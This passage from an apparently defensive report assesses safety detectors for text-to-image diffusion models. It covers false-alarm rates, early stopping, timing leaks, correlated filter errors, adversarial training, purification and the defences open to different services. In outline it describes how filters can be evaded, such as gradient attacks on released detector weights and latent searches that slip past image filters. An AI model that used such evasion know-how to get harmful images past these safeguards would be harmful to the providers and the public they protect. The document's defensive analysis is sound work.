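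The detectors wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often when those prompts resembled unsafe ones. After all three detectors had trained on 200 such prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3% of another set of them on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 8.3% on version 3.5. IGD wrongly flagged about 16%, and Wukong 18% to 20%.

CSTI reduced the time for a stopped request by 61% to 72%. On Z-Image, for example, a stopped request took 23 seconds instead of 62. CSTI doesn't suit every generator. FLUX.2 klein can finish in four steps, before CSTI's first measurement, and CSTI has nothing to compare if a model skips the prompt-free run.

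CSTI measures the difference the prompt makes, so it could miss explicit content that comes mainly from the noise. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Using a detector's warning

Most requests to a general service are harmless, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can stop more harmless requests than prohibited ones. If one request in 100 is for prohibited content, 10,000 requests include 100 prohibited and 9,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 94% of prohibited requests at this false-alarm rate would correctly stop 94 requests and wrongly stop 495. A provider could let flagged requests finish and send the pictures to a slower, more accurate check, but it would then lose the time saved by stopping them early.

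Providers can also change the picture instead of refusing the request, though users may not get the picture they asked for. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small controller that weakens the unsafe part of the noise prediction when a detector's score rises. The detector was trained to imitate the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, so it probably repeats some of their mistakes.

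Early stopping can also reveal information that the provider meant to hide. If one refusal arrives after two seconds and another after ten, the user can guess which check stopped each request. The provider can prevent this by delaying the early refusal, which requires no further computation on the image.

### Nobody tested an informed attacker

In these experiments, no one designed an attack specifically against any of the five detectors. The tests of IGD, Wukong and CSTI use disguised prompts from attacks that other researchers had aimed at other safeguards. FlowGuard's main experiments don't include attacks, and InGuard's developers leave resistance to adversarial rewriting for future work.

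A detector's good results against existing attacks can be misleading, as they were for Defense-GAN. These detectors are trained networks, so anyone who has their weights could compute gradients through them. A hosted provider can keep the weights secret and draw the noise itself, which protects both the detector and the final filter. If it releases the detector with an open model, users can study or remove it.

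### When only a finished latent arrives

A decoding service receives the latent after the user has finished denoising it elsewhere. The service has no predicted noise for IGD, no activations for Wukong and no prompt for CSTI's comparison. It therefore can't use these detectors unless it runs the generator again, which would take more compute and which their developers didn't test.

| System | Input | Stage of the check | Could it check a finished latent? |
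|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | No |
| Wukong | Features inside the U-Net | Step 10 of 50 | No |
| FlowGuard | Rough picture from the latent | Step 20 of 50 in the main test | Probably |
| InGuard's latent detector | Estimated clean latent | About halfway | Probably |
| CSTI | Difference the prompt makes inside the network | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | No |

FlowGuard's training includes latents from step 49, and its F1 rose to about 0.95 at that stage. Training for InGuard's detector began with latents of real photographs, which have the same format as a finished latent. But neither system's developers tested it on deliberately altered latents.

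Even a detector that accepts finished latents adds little by itself, because the service has to decode the latent anyway, usually in less than a second, and can then run an ordinary image filter. A latent detector might stop some requests before decoding or serve as a second check. It shouldn't replace the image filter, because users receive the image and the detector could misclassify the latent.

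### Adding a second filter

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of prohibited images and the provider blocks a picture if either filter flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 1%, and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, write $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses. The combined miss rate is then

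$$0.0001+0.0099\,\rho.$$

| Correlation between misses | Both filters miss | Misses per 100,000 prohibited images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 1% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between filters' errors leaves about eleven times as many misses as independence would. A provider should therefore choose filters that differ in training data, design and the image features they use. Combining several filters that all rely on CLIP may help less than expected. Detectors that run during generation use different inputs from picture filters and might share fewer errors with them, but none of their developers measured this.

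Combining filters that make different errors also produces more false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless pictures, together they block nearly 4% when their errors are independent and 2% when both err on the same pictures.

How the provider combines the scores also matters. Han and Lee use a weighted average of their two checkers' scores. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.05 average 0.475, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the picture through even though one score strongly indicates that it is unsafe. Blocking when either score is high avoids this but causes more false alarms.

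The table's figures are based on the assumption that the prohibited images come from ordinary use. If someone searches for images that get past the first filter, the second filter could miss those images much more than 1% of the time. In Shaar and colleagues' test on object classifiers, most images designed to fool one network also fooled others. To find out whether the same is true of safety filters, a provider would have to measure the second filter's miss rate on images found by searching against the first.

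### Training on difficult pictures and purifying them

A provider can look for its own filter's mistakes more easily than an outsider, because it has the filter's weights. People then need to judge the pictures it finds, because if the provider labels harmless ones as explicit and trains on them, the filter will learn to block harmless pictures.

Such training improved Jalal and colleagues' digit classifier. The difficult examples should include harmless ones close to the limit, which is why InGuard's developers trained their latent detector on suggestive but non-explicit images.

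Providers also have to train the filter against the kind of attack they want to stop, since Morlock and Wang's gains against altered pixels didn't carry over to a latent search. A provider worried about chosen latents should test the retrained filter with a new latent search, because good results on the training pictures may only show that the filter has memorised them.

Providers can also use purification, which alters a copy of the picture before the filter scores it, for example by adding noise and removing it again, to try to destroy whatever misleads the filter. This makes the most sense for faint patterns in the pixels. A picture from a latent search has already passed through a decoder, and the coarse changes made by Latent Transfer Attack survived purification better than those made by other methods.

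Purification can also introduce errors, as encoding and decoding photographs alone did in that test. It might blur explicit content in the purified copy while leaving it clear in the original. The provider can guard against this by scoring both versions and blocking the picture if either score is too high. That takes longer and, like adding a second filter, increases false alarms.

### Options for each type of service

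A provider's best options depend on how much of the process it controls:

| Defence | Hosted generator | Decoding service | Publishing platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the noise | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse users' latents | Yes | Only by closing the service | Doesn't receive latents |
| Hide scores and limit attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detect content during generation | Yes | No, though some detectors may accept finished latents | No |
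| Combine filters and train on difficult pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purify a copy before scoring | Possible, but weak against latent searches | Possible, but weak against latent searches | More useful for edited pixels |

The provider of a hosted generator should start by drawing the initial noise itself and refusing latents supplied by customers, because this prevents the search and takes little away from most customers. It can still let them choose seeds. Detection during generation then mainly saves computing time and adds a different check. The provider still needs to filter finished images, since explicit ones can get through by chance.

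A decoding service exists to decode latents, so it can't refuse them. If its decoder is public, expensive defences would do little except keep prohibited pictures off the company's own servers. Several filters that work differently, along with strict limits on attempts, would help much more if the decoder is private.

A publishing platform can't control how a picture was made. It can hide the filter's scores, but users can still see whether their upload appears, so limits on repeated rejections matter. The platform also receives photographs, and pictures whose pixels someone edited after generation. Purification has a better chance of removing faint patterns from these, because they haven't necessarily passed through a decoder. The platform can also hold borderline pictures for human review, which is harder for a generator that promises results within seconds.
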